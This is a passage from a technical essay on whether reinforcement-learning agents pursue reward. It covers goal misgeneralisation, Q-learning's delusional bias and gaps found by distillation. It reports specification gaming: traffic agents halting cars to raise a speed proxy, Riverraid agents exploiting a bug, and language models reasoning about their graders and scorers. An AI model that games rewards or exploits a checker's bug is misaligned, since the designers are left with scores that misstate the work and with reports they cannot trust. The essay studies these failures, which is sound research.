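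However, answers can improve over repeated attempts for reasons other than reward. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks and changed the rewards in the prompt. Reversing the rewards, replacing them with random numbers or removing them left the improvement almost unchanged, even when the instructions told the model to reason about reward. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts also worked as well as unaltered ones. Kwon and colleagues find that the models do read the reward, but that it has little effect. This weakens the case that such improvement comes from learning from rewards, at least when the prompt contains only raw attempts and scores.

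Networks trained specifically to learn while they act may make more use of reward. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict both the best action and the value of the current situation from a compact summary of past experience. It outperformed other methods, especially when it learned from examples of poor play, because copying those examples would repeat their mistakes.

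### Reward as information

An agent that adapts in this way uses the reward it observes while it acts, whereas an agent following a fixed rule such as "go to the green lamp" would do the same whatever reward it observed. But an agent can use reward to work out which task it faces without pursuing reward wherever it comes from.

One agent pulls one of the two levers, works out from the result which lever pays, and pulls that lever for the rest of the episode. Another keeps checking the results and switches levers whenever a pull doesn't pay. Both earn 9.5 on average in training. If the levers swap roles after five pulls, the first agent earns 4.5 on average and the second earns 8.5.

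Even the better agent may not be pursuing reward in general. Suppose we add a button that gives a reward of 2 and a sign that explains this. An agent whose rule covers only the levers will keep pulling them, even though it responds to every reward it receives. An agent that pursues reward by any means will press the button if it can understand the sign.

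## Does training find the best policy a network can represent?

The fruit-picking robot stopped improving at a score of 0.6, although its controller could represent a rule that scored 0.9. More data would not have helped, because the scores it compared were already exact. The methods that train neural networks can get stuck in a similar way, and some of them aren't designed to find the best-in-class policy.

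### Small steps can lead the wrong way

Policy-gradient methods estimate how small changes to a policy would affect its expected reward, then change the policy in the direction that increases it most. Expected reward is the right quantity to maximise, but these methods can stop at any policy that no small change improves.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. At each step, the agent chooses which state to be in next. Staying on the left costs 1, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. The policy has one parameter, θ, the probability of choosing right in either state. If the discount factor is above one half, always choosing right (θ = 1) is optimal among all policies, so the representation gap is zero.

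The long-run average cost per step is

(1 − θ)² × 1 + 2θ(1 − θ) × 2 = 1 + 2θ − 3θ².

The average loss per step is 1 when θ = 0, rises to 1.33 at θ = 1/3, and falls to 0 at θ = 1. It rises at first because an agent that rarely chooses right loses 2 when it crosses over, then usually goes straight back and loses 2 again. If training starts with θ well below 1/3, it moves θ towards 0 and keeps it there, leaving a training gap of 1 per step.

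Policy iteration, an older method, avoids this trap if it can use any policy. In each state, it switches to the action that would be best if the current policy made all later choices. It moves from "always go left" to "stay where you are", and then to "always go right". The agent in the example can represent "always go right" but not "stay where you are", which needs a different θ in each state. Bhandari and Russo prove that, given varied enough starting states, every stopping point is optimal if each such improvement stays within the policy class and the search for it has no bad stopping points. Some simple classes meet these conditions, but a network of limited size may not.

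The example also shows what the guarantees of Sherman and colleagues require. Any blend of two settings of θ is another setting of θ, so the class is convex, unlike the fruit-picking robot's. It fails their other condition, variational gradient dominance, which *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) states as

gap to the best-in-class policy ≤ C × (largest gain that a small step promises) + ε.

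At θ = 0, no small step has any predicted gain, so ε must be at least as large as the whole gap, which makes the inequality uninformative.

### States the agent rarely visits

A small change to the policy in one state affects the expected return in proportion to how often the current policy visits that state. Suppose a corridor has 20 doors, the agent picks the right handle at each door half the time, and one mistake ends the attempt. It reaches the reward at the far end about once in a million attempts. Getting slightly better at any one door hardly changes its expected return, so training makes little progress. If some attempts started at the last door, the agent could first learn to open that door and then work backwards. Bhandari and Russo assume varied starts of this kind, which a simulator can provide but the real world often can't.

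Weighting states by visits also has an advantage, because when a policy can't be right everywhere, it makes sense to be right where the agent spends its time. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) studies agents that sort states into groups and must act the same way throughout each group. Let ε be the largest difference in an action's value between two states in the same group. Wherever a policy-gradient method stops, its policy loses at most ε per step compared with the unrestricted optimum. In the left-right example ε is 2, so the loss of 1 is within the bound.

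Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of each action and then switches to whichever looks best. Its loss can be proportional to ε/(1 − γ), and 1/(1 − γ) is 100 when γ = 0.99. Both methods can represent the same policies, so the difference comes entirely from how they search. How they weight states explains only part of the difference, because Russo shows that policy iteration can do just as badly when it weights states by visits but still switches abruptly.

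### Q-learning solves a different problem

Q-learning adjusts its estimate for each action towards the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action, without measuring the policy's total reward. Singh and colleagues show that if some states look alike and the agent explores with a fixed random policy, the estimates converge to the correct values for an imaginary environment. In that environment, the hidden state is redrawn at random each time the agent receives an observation, using the frequencies that occurred during exploration.

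We can apply their result to the earlier example with two identical-looking states, where the correct action is always the opposite of the last one. Suppose the agent explores by choosing A 60 per cent of the time. It is then in state a, where B is correct, 60 per cent of the time. B therefore earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and A earns −0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates satisfy

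Q(B) = 0.2 + 0.9 × Q(B), so Q(B) = 2, and Q(A) = −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6.

The agent concludes that it should always choose B, and expects a return of 2. But B is correct only while the agent keeps choosing A often enough. Always choosing B returns −9 on average, while tossing a coin returns 0. If the agent had chosen A 40 per cent of the time while exploring, it would have settled on always choosing A, with the same result. Unlimited data only makes these estimates more precise.

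Here both deterministic policies are equally bad, so Q-learning can't miss the best deterministic policy. Singh and colleagues conjecture that in general it won't find even that policy.

### Values that no single policy can earn

Q-learning can also fail when the agent sees the full state but estimates values using a function with too few parameters. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call one cause delusional bias. Each update is calculated as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. Over many updates, the estimates can come to depend on a combination of actions that no policy the function can represent would take.

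Their smallest example has four states in a row, and no discounting. The agent starts in s₁. Action a₂ moves it to the next state, and in s₄ it earns 2 and ends the episode. Action a₁ ends the episode in every state, except that in s₁ it earns 0.3 and has a 0.1 probability of sending the agent to s₄. All other rewards are 0. The agent has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, from which it calculates these estimates:

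| State | Estimate for a₁ | Estimate for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| s₂ | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| s₃ | 0 | −θ₁ |
| s₄ | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

The unrestricted optimum takes a₂ everywhere and earns 2. The agent can't do this, because it would need a positive θ₁ to prefer a₂ in s₂ and a negative θ₁ to prefer it in s₃. The best policy the agent can represent takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₄, and earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0.5 produces this policy.

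Q-learning doesn't find this policy. To represent the reward of 2 in s₄, θ₁ has to fall towards −2. This also makes s₃ look valuable, so the updates for a₂ in s₂ push 0.8θ₁, and therefore θ₁, back up. But if θ₁ became positive, the agent would no longer choose a₂ in s₃, and s₃ would lose the value these updates depend on. When the agent takes random actions half the time while learning, the parameters settle at θ₁ ≈ −0.235 and θ₂ ≈ 0.279. In s₄, a₁ then looks slightly better than a₂ (0.279 against 0.235), so the agent gives up the reward of 2 and earns 0.3. The representation gap is 1.5 and the training gap is 0.2.

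To fix this, Lu and colleagues attach to each value the set of parameter settings that would justify it, which they call an information set. The value of 2 for a₂ in s₃ requires a negative θ₁, but choosing a₂ in s₂ requires a positive one, so the algorithm doesn't pass the value back through that choice. It passes the 2 from s₄ back to a₁ in s₁, because θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0.5 allow both choices, and so finds the policy worth 0.5.

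Lu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best-in-class policy when it stores separate values for every state and action. In small grid worlds with randomly chosen features, it came close to the unrestricted optimum, while standard methods ended with policies of zero value in 19 of 20 trials. But it must repeatedly check whether any parameter setting could produce a given set of choices, which is quick for linear functions but NP-hard for deep networks. *ConQUR* (2020) offers an approximate version for deep Q-learning that penalises inconsistent choices and searches among several candidate value functions.

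Delusional bias can also make it better to train an agent for the wrong objective. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, an agent trained to maximise only its next reward earns more total reward than one trained to maximise the total. The foraging birds also found more food when they pursued something besides food, but here the different goal makes up for a flaw in training.

### What a simple agent can guarantee

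Despite these failures, a version of Q-learning has a guarantee that holds in any environment. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study an agent with a fixed rule for updating its agent state. The agent stores a value for each pair of agent state and action, and counts how often it has tried each pair. It starts with optimistic values and adds a bonus that shrinks as a pair's count grows. It also looks further ahead as it gains experience.

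How well this agent does depends on what its agent state leaves out. Different histories can lead to the same agent state, and the same action may be worth more after some of them than after others. The distortion is the largest such difference, measured in total discounted reward under optimal play. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou prove that the agent's long-run average reward per step falls short of the unrestricted optimum by at most four times the distortion. In some environments, even the best policy that uses the same agent state falls short by the full distortion.

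So the benchmark is the unrestricted optimum. The theorem bounds the sum of the representation gap and the training gap, but doesn't show that the agent finds the best-in-class policy. The learning time depends on the number of agent states and actions, and on how long it takes to measure the average reward of the best-in-class policy. It doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but can still be very long. With zero distortion, the bound on the average loss per step eventually shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/5), where T is the number of steps, so reducing the bound tenfold then takes 100,000 times as many steps.

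The guarantee is also uninformative when distortion is large. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If we rescale the rewards in the example with two identical-looking states to fit that range, an agent without memory has a distortion of 1. The theorem then limits its loss to at most 4 per step, but no agent can lose more than 1 per step anyway.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou also give an example where methods that take small steps get stuck but the simple agent does not. An agent runs a service station where each arriving customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always takes one step. Slow service is free but has only a one-half chance of finishing at each step. Customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. Always serving fast earns the most, $0.50 per step.

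An agent that starts with slow service and tries fast service 10 per cent of the time has only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of serving twelve consecutive customers in one step each. So it pays for fast service without improving its reputation, and goes back to slow service. The optimistic agent eventually does better, even though its agent state records only whether a customer is present.

### The same network with a teacher

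For a large network, distillation can put a minimum on the gap between the best policy the network can represent and the one reinforcement learning finds. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. If the student scores higher than a network with the same architecture trained by reinforcement learning, the architecture can represent a better policy than reinforcement learning found. The gap is at least the difference between the two scores.

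*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, makes this comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions. It trained another only to imitate 800,000 samples produced with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems each copy solved, averaged over single attempts:

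| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

On AIME, the training gap was therefore at least 25.6 points. The two copies learned from different data, so we can't tell how much of this gap comes from the learning method and how much from the teacher's knowledge. Either way, 32 billion parameters are enough for the higher score. But these are test scores, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning may have been closer to the best possible reward on its own training questions.

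When training fails to find a policy that a network can represent, the failure can look like a lack of capacity. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve a 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, and DeepSeek recommends larger models for such training. Yet a distilled model of about that size scored 55.5 per cent on AIME.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found that distillation on only 920 examples clearly beat reinforcement learning from the same base model. The distilled model more often tried several approaches and monitored its own reasoning, habits that reinforcement learning did little to strengthen. However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with a stronger reinforcement learning recipe reasons more accurately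 than a distilled one. The gap that DeepSeek measured between distillation and reinforcement learning was therefore partly due to its reinforcement learning recipe.

More recent experiments show gaps of different sizes. *RLiD* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 80 to 86 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, through its own reinforcement learning, and at least 99 per cent by imitating a teacher. In the puzzle game Sokoban, students that first imitated a teacher reached about 76 per cent after 150 rounds of reinforcement learning. Reaching that score without a teacher took about 1,000 rounds, so the teacher mainly saved time. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters scored 56.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench when a teacher's preferences guided its reinforcement learning, about three points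 more than with either reinforcement learning or distillation alone.

A teacher can be smaller than its student. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a large agent that learned partly from a smaller one matched the smaller agent's final score with about a tenth of the experience, and later beat that score by 43 per cent.

A student may fail to match its teacher for reasons other than limited capacity, such as the teacher seeing things that the student can't. *RAIL* (2026) studied teachers with this advantage. In two of its environments, students trained directly with reinforcement learning did better than students that imitated ordinary teachers. When the teachers were instead trained to act in ways that a student could reproduce, the students matched them perfectly in both environments.

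One way to test whether a network falls short because it can't represent a better policy is to make it larger. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes small student networks that learned to imitate a teacher, which was a network of the same size assisted by a search program. The gap between student and teacher shrank when the student was larger or could write out more reasoning, which suggests that capacity had been the limit. This isn't conclusive, because larger networks can also be easier to train.

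### From the best policy to the trained one

An argument about which policy is best for a given capacity predicts the trained policy only if the training gap, meaning how much less the trained policy earns than the best one, is small enough. Suppose the best policy in a class pursues reward, and a heuristic in that class earns m less. We can rule out that training produced the heuristic only if the gap is smaller than m. Christiano's argument that training favours agents that predict what will be rewarded also depends on the gap being small enough.

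In the earlier example where the food dispenser stands away from the lamp in 10 per cent of rooms, the lamp-follower earns 0.90 and the agent that looks for the food earns 0.92. Only a training gap below 0.02 would rule out lamp-following, and even then some other heuristic might earn 0.91.

A larger gap matters less if we know which policies training tends to miss. Suppose the lamp-follower starts to develop a search for the dispenser. Searching takes 8 per cent of its reward from the beginning, but at first finds only half of the dispensers that stand away from the lamp. The agent then earns 0.92 × (0.90 + 0.05) = 0.874, less than the 0.90 it earned by following the lamp. The search has to find about 78 per cent of those dispensers before the agent does better than it did by following the lamp. Training in small steps would therefore tend to stop at lamp-following, even though the best-in-class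 policy searches for the dispenser.

Training can instead lead to the policy that looks for the food if the network already searches well enough to start above the 78 per cent threshold, perhaps because it has imitated a teacher that does. Each further improvement in its search then raises its reward.

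## What have trained agents been found to do?

If training in small steps tends to stop at a heuristic, many trained agents should fail the lamp test, in which the source of reward moves but the familiar cue does not. Since 2021, researchers have run versions of this test on trained networks, which have often failed it. Other researchers have looked for plans inside networks, or read what language models write before they act.

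### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left-hand end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

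Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a failure of capability, the agent gets stuck or dies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents scored worse on most of 32 variations of 17 Atari games, even though the variations were meant to be simpler, and concludes that the agents had learned shortcuts. But lower scores alone don't show that the agents were pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent that can't play the altered game would also score worse.

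To separate the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that an agent was heading for a particular cell of a grid with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule without any goal. In a small example, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also can't identify reward-pursuit, because an agent that plans its way to something other than reward is still goal-directed.

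High scores can mislead too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It got the coin in 59 per cent of 50,000 test levels where the coin was placed at random, but an agent that runs to the right will touch many coins on its way. The score was only 3.6 percentage points above the baseline, and that lead may have come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

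When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) varied the range of positions instead, and agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, the agents kept using location as a cue until that area was quite large.

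Sometimes training gives an agent no reason to prefer one cue over another. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line, so following the colour and following the shape earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Agents can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In a game called Keys and Chests, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in their own inventory.

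The foraging experiments left open whether gradient training can produce an agent that pursues something other than its reward. The Keys and Chests agent behaves as if it had an internal reward for keys, although nobody gave it one. But a fixed rule such as "go to the nearest key" could produce much the same behaviour, and the experiment doesn't distinguish such a rule from an internal reward.

### A prediction of reward that the agent doesn't follow

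The CoinRun agents trained by Langosco and colleagues did contain a part that predicts how much reward will follow, called the critic. Its predictions are used only to train the actor, the part that chooses actions. In a sample of 950 images from the game, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

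The actor had learned something different from the critic. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This agent doesn't meet the definition of reward-pursuit used here, for two reasons. Its prediction of reward depends on the wrong cue, and it doesn't choose its actions by that prediction.

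Such tests can rule out reward-pursuit more easily than they can establish it. These experiments don't show whether an agent that turns back for the coin is pursuing reward or just coins, because none of them moved the reward from the coin to something else.

### How rare can the telling levels be?

The 2 per cent in CoinRun leaves open how often training has to separate the true goal from the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the most reward.

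Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues only the proxy matches the best policy's return in the other levels and gets at most 1 less in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best policy's. If training can only get within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, training may well produce such an agent. For example, this could happen if 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing and training can only get within 0.01 of the best average return.

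Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging policies by their regret instead of their average reward. Regret is the difference between what the agent earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and training tries to make this worst case as good as possible. The change can alter which policy is best. In the lamp example, suppose the dispenser stands away from the lamp in 5 per cent of rooms, and the best possible score in every room is 1:

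| Policy | Food at the lamp | Food elsewhere | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Look for the food | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The agent that follows the lamp still gets more reward on average, but the agent that looks for the food has a lower maximum regret, no matter how rarely the food is away from the lamp.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best reward under any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent could carry out any policy, including one with no regret on any level, but a limited agent may have no such policy. In the example, its lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.08, so its guarantee is weaker by that amount.

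They tested the idea in three grid worlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. One share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent across training runs, and they compared the results with training on none or only on such levels. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels standard training needed before the agents pursued the true goal, with the earlier CoinRun result for comparison:

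| Game | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| CoinRun | Go right | 2% or less |

Langosco and colleagues didn't test shares between 0 and 2 per cent in CoinRun, so the real threshold there may be below 2 per cent. On the dish task, standard training became slightly more robust when it ran for much longer, as one would expect if part of the problem is a training gap.

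The regret-based methods usually did better. They store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on these more often. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them led to the right goal when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also edits stored levels to create similar ones. When it could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

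In practice, nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated level, so the methods estimate it, for example from the highest score the agent has reached there. If a level has three reachable chests but the agent has never opened more than one, the estimated best result is one chest, and opening one gives an estimated regret of zero. In Keys and Chests, such underestimates made the most advanced method do worse than standard training.

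The methods also depend on distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, the agents learned the right goal only if the editing process could create some. In every level, the reward still came from cheese or chests. An agent whose only goal is to get cheese has no regret in any cheese level, so minimising regret does not train it to seek reward from other sources.

### Larger networks and flawed rewards

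The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though their reward function was good. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the effects of flawed reward functions. They trained agents on a proxy reward, judged them by a separate true reward (the designer's reward in this report), and varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000.

Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward, but in five of nine cases they earned less true reward. In four of these, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size.

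| Environment | Proxy rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was for a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the other traffic didn't have to slow down.

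For example, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car merge would slow all 21 to 28. If that car stops instead, the average speed is 20 × 30/21 ≈ 28.6, which is better by the proxy, although one car never arrives.

The other failures were less obvious. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital admissions and average restrictions low. This was good for health and the economy, but the proxy did not count the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall, even after counting a saving of $1,350 for each hospital visit avoided.

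Larger networks earn more of the reward they are trained on, but this doesn't show that they pursue reward more. They could earn it by following a fixed rule such as "stop on the slip road", without predicting average speed at all. One way to check would be to put most of the traffic on the slip road, so that stopping there would lower the average speed. An agent that predicted the effect of its actions on reward would then merge, while one with the fixed rule would still stop. Pan and colleagues didn't run such a test, so their results don't show how larger networks exploit the reward.

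Some agents trained on the game Riverraid exploited a bug in a way that looks even more like reward-pursuit, though they could also have stumbled on the bug by trial and error. The agents earned reward for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. The bug kept their plane at the start of the level while the simulation went on, so they collected reward without playing.

The experiments don't show whether larger networks earned more proxy reward because they could carry out more policies or because they were easier to train. Relaxing other limits can lower the true reward without raising the proxy reward. With network size held constant, a traffic agent that could adjust its acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the COVID-19 task, more accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect.

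A proxy can also fail while still correlating with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in nearly all their tasks, even for some networks that exploited the proxy. The correlation was usually weaker late in training than early on. A designer who tests a proxy on an untrained or small network may therefore overestimate its safety.

### Network size and task variety together

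No published study appears to have tested whether the effect of capacity depends on task variety, as the break-even calculation suggested. Such a test would require training networks of several sizes on several numbers of environments, then checking what each one pursues.

*RLVE* (2025) trained several language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 automatically checked reasoning environments. Training on more environments consistently improved performance on environments the models had not trained on. More data from the same environment didn't substitute for more environments, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. But the study measured how well the models solved new problems, which doesn't distinguish between a model that follows instructions, one that predicts the checker's verdict and one with a large stock of reasoning skills, since all three could improve in this way.

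*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) tests what robots respond to. If every recording of one task comes from a left-hand camera and every recording of another comes from a right-hand one, a robot can tell the tasks apart by the camera angle and ignore the instructions. When the researchers made each set of recordings more varied, or made the sets more alike, most of the models went from relying completely on such shortcuts to having some success without them. The models stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task properly. However, more varied object positions didn't help one model, probably because it received no language input.

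These robots learned from recorded data, not by trial and error with a reward. Success therefore shows that a model no longer depends on the shortcut, but not that it predicts reward. The experiments also used different settings for different models, so they can't show whether model size changed the effect of variety.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Behaviour alone often can't show whether an agent planned its actions or followed rules that produced the same actions. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining a network's internal activity. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps.

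In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a separate model of the game. Its network has three recurrent layers and updates each one three times before every move. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found that such agents solve more puzzles when given extra computing time. This suggests that the agents plan, but complicated heuristics could also explain it.

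Bush and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity at each square the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. The network therefore held information about moves the agent had not yet made, and this information, combined across squares, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

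A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the routes. They designed levels with a short and a long way to the goal. Normally, the agent took the short one. They then altered the network's activity so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way, compared with controls that used random probes:

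| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's path, random control | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's path | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's path, random control | 32% | 31% | 4% |

So the internal routes influence what the agent does, and they improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, its routes matched its later moves more and more closely over the 15 extra updates. During training, the routes became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from waiting.

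Planning also requires comparing the consequences of different actions, and the evidence that the agent does this is less direct. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent starts with an obvious route, finds it blocked and switches to a longer one, or reassigns a box to a different target. The agent seems to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They describe this evidence as qualitative and leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

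The experiments also don't show whether the agent plans in order to earn reward or to put boxes on targets. Throughout, it earned reward by putting boxes on targets, so either aim would produce the same routes. Editing its planned routes even led it to solve the puzzle less efficiently, which shows that its plans control its moves, but not whether it originally chose those plans by predicting reward.

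### Look-ahead that loses to habit

The chess network Leela offers a more complicated picture. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied puzzles that the network solves without an external search. They used three tests:

- They copied activity from a slightly altered position into the original one, a square at a time. The squares to which pieces would move later in the solution had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.
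- They blocked a connection that carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. This also had a large effect on how likely the network was to choose the right move.
- They trained probes to predict the third move of the solution from the network's activity.

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that Leela considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

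But the same network sometimes finds the right move and then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" in a collection where the network solved 23,601 comparable ones.

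Jenner and colleagues' three tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. Its last layers, however, shifted increasingly towards safe moves. In a general set of puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones required a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of those the network solved. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection. In the general set, the same change led it to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but to fail 129 it had previously solved.

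Leela learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it chose the right move in 99 per cent of them, so the training objective didn't cause the mistakes. Such positions had probably never come up in training. The network's preference for safe moves works well in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The last layer greatly improves ordinary play, raising the network's rating in their tournament from 1670 to 2268.

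Leela also predicts who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this prediction was more favourable after the right move than after the move the network chose. The network could have picked the right move in these cases by comparing the two predictions, but that takes a separate pass for each position, and it had only one pass to choose its move. The single-pass player therefore doesn't reliably choose moves by their predicted reward.

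Sandmann and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of an algorithm that works for all numbers. A network that plays chess or adds numbers well may therefore contain a plan, a set of heuristics, or both. These findings would hold whether or not the network wants reward, because winning the game or getting the sum right was always the rewarded outcome.

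### What language models write about reward

Language models offer another kind of evidence because they often write out their reasoning before they act. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of scheming, reported cases of language models reasoning explicitly about reward during reinforcement learning, although no one had set out to produce this reasoning. In August 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, concluded that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

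Such reasoning shows that a trained model can represent the process that scores it as something separate from the task. The CoinRun experiments couldn't show this, because an agent can seek coins without knowing that a score exists. But we can't tell from individual cases how common this reasoning is, or whether larger models and more varied training make it more likely.

It can also be hard to tell what "reward" refers to in a model's reasoning. It could be the approval of the person who set the task, acceptance by an automatic checker, or whatever changes the model's weights. In training, these usually favour the same behaviour. But if the checker has a bug, a model aiming for approval would report it, while one aiming to pass the checker would exploit it.

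Higher reward also doesn't prove that thinking about reward helped. Suppose a model mentions the grader in a tenth of its attempts, and earns 0.9 on average in those and 0.8 in the rest. The difference may arise only because the model mentions the grader more often in tasks where the grader is easy to satisfy. Researchers would have to compare attempts at the same task, or remove the remarks about the grader and let the model continue from there, much as Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's routes. If the model's actions stayed the same, the remarks probably weren't the reason for them.

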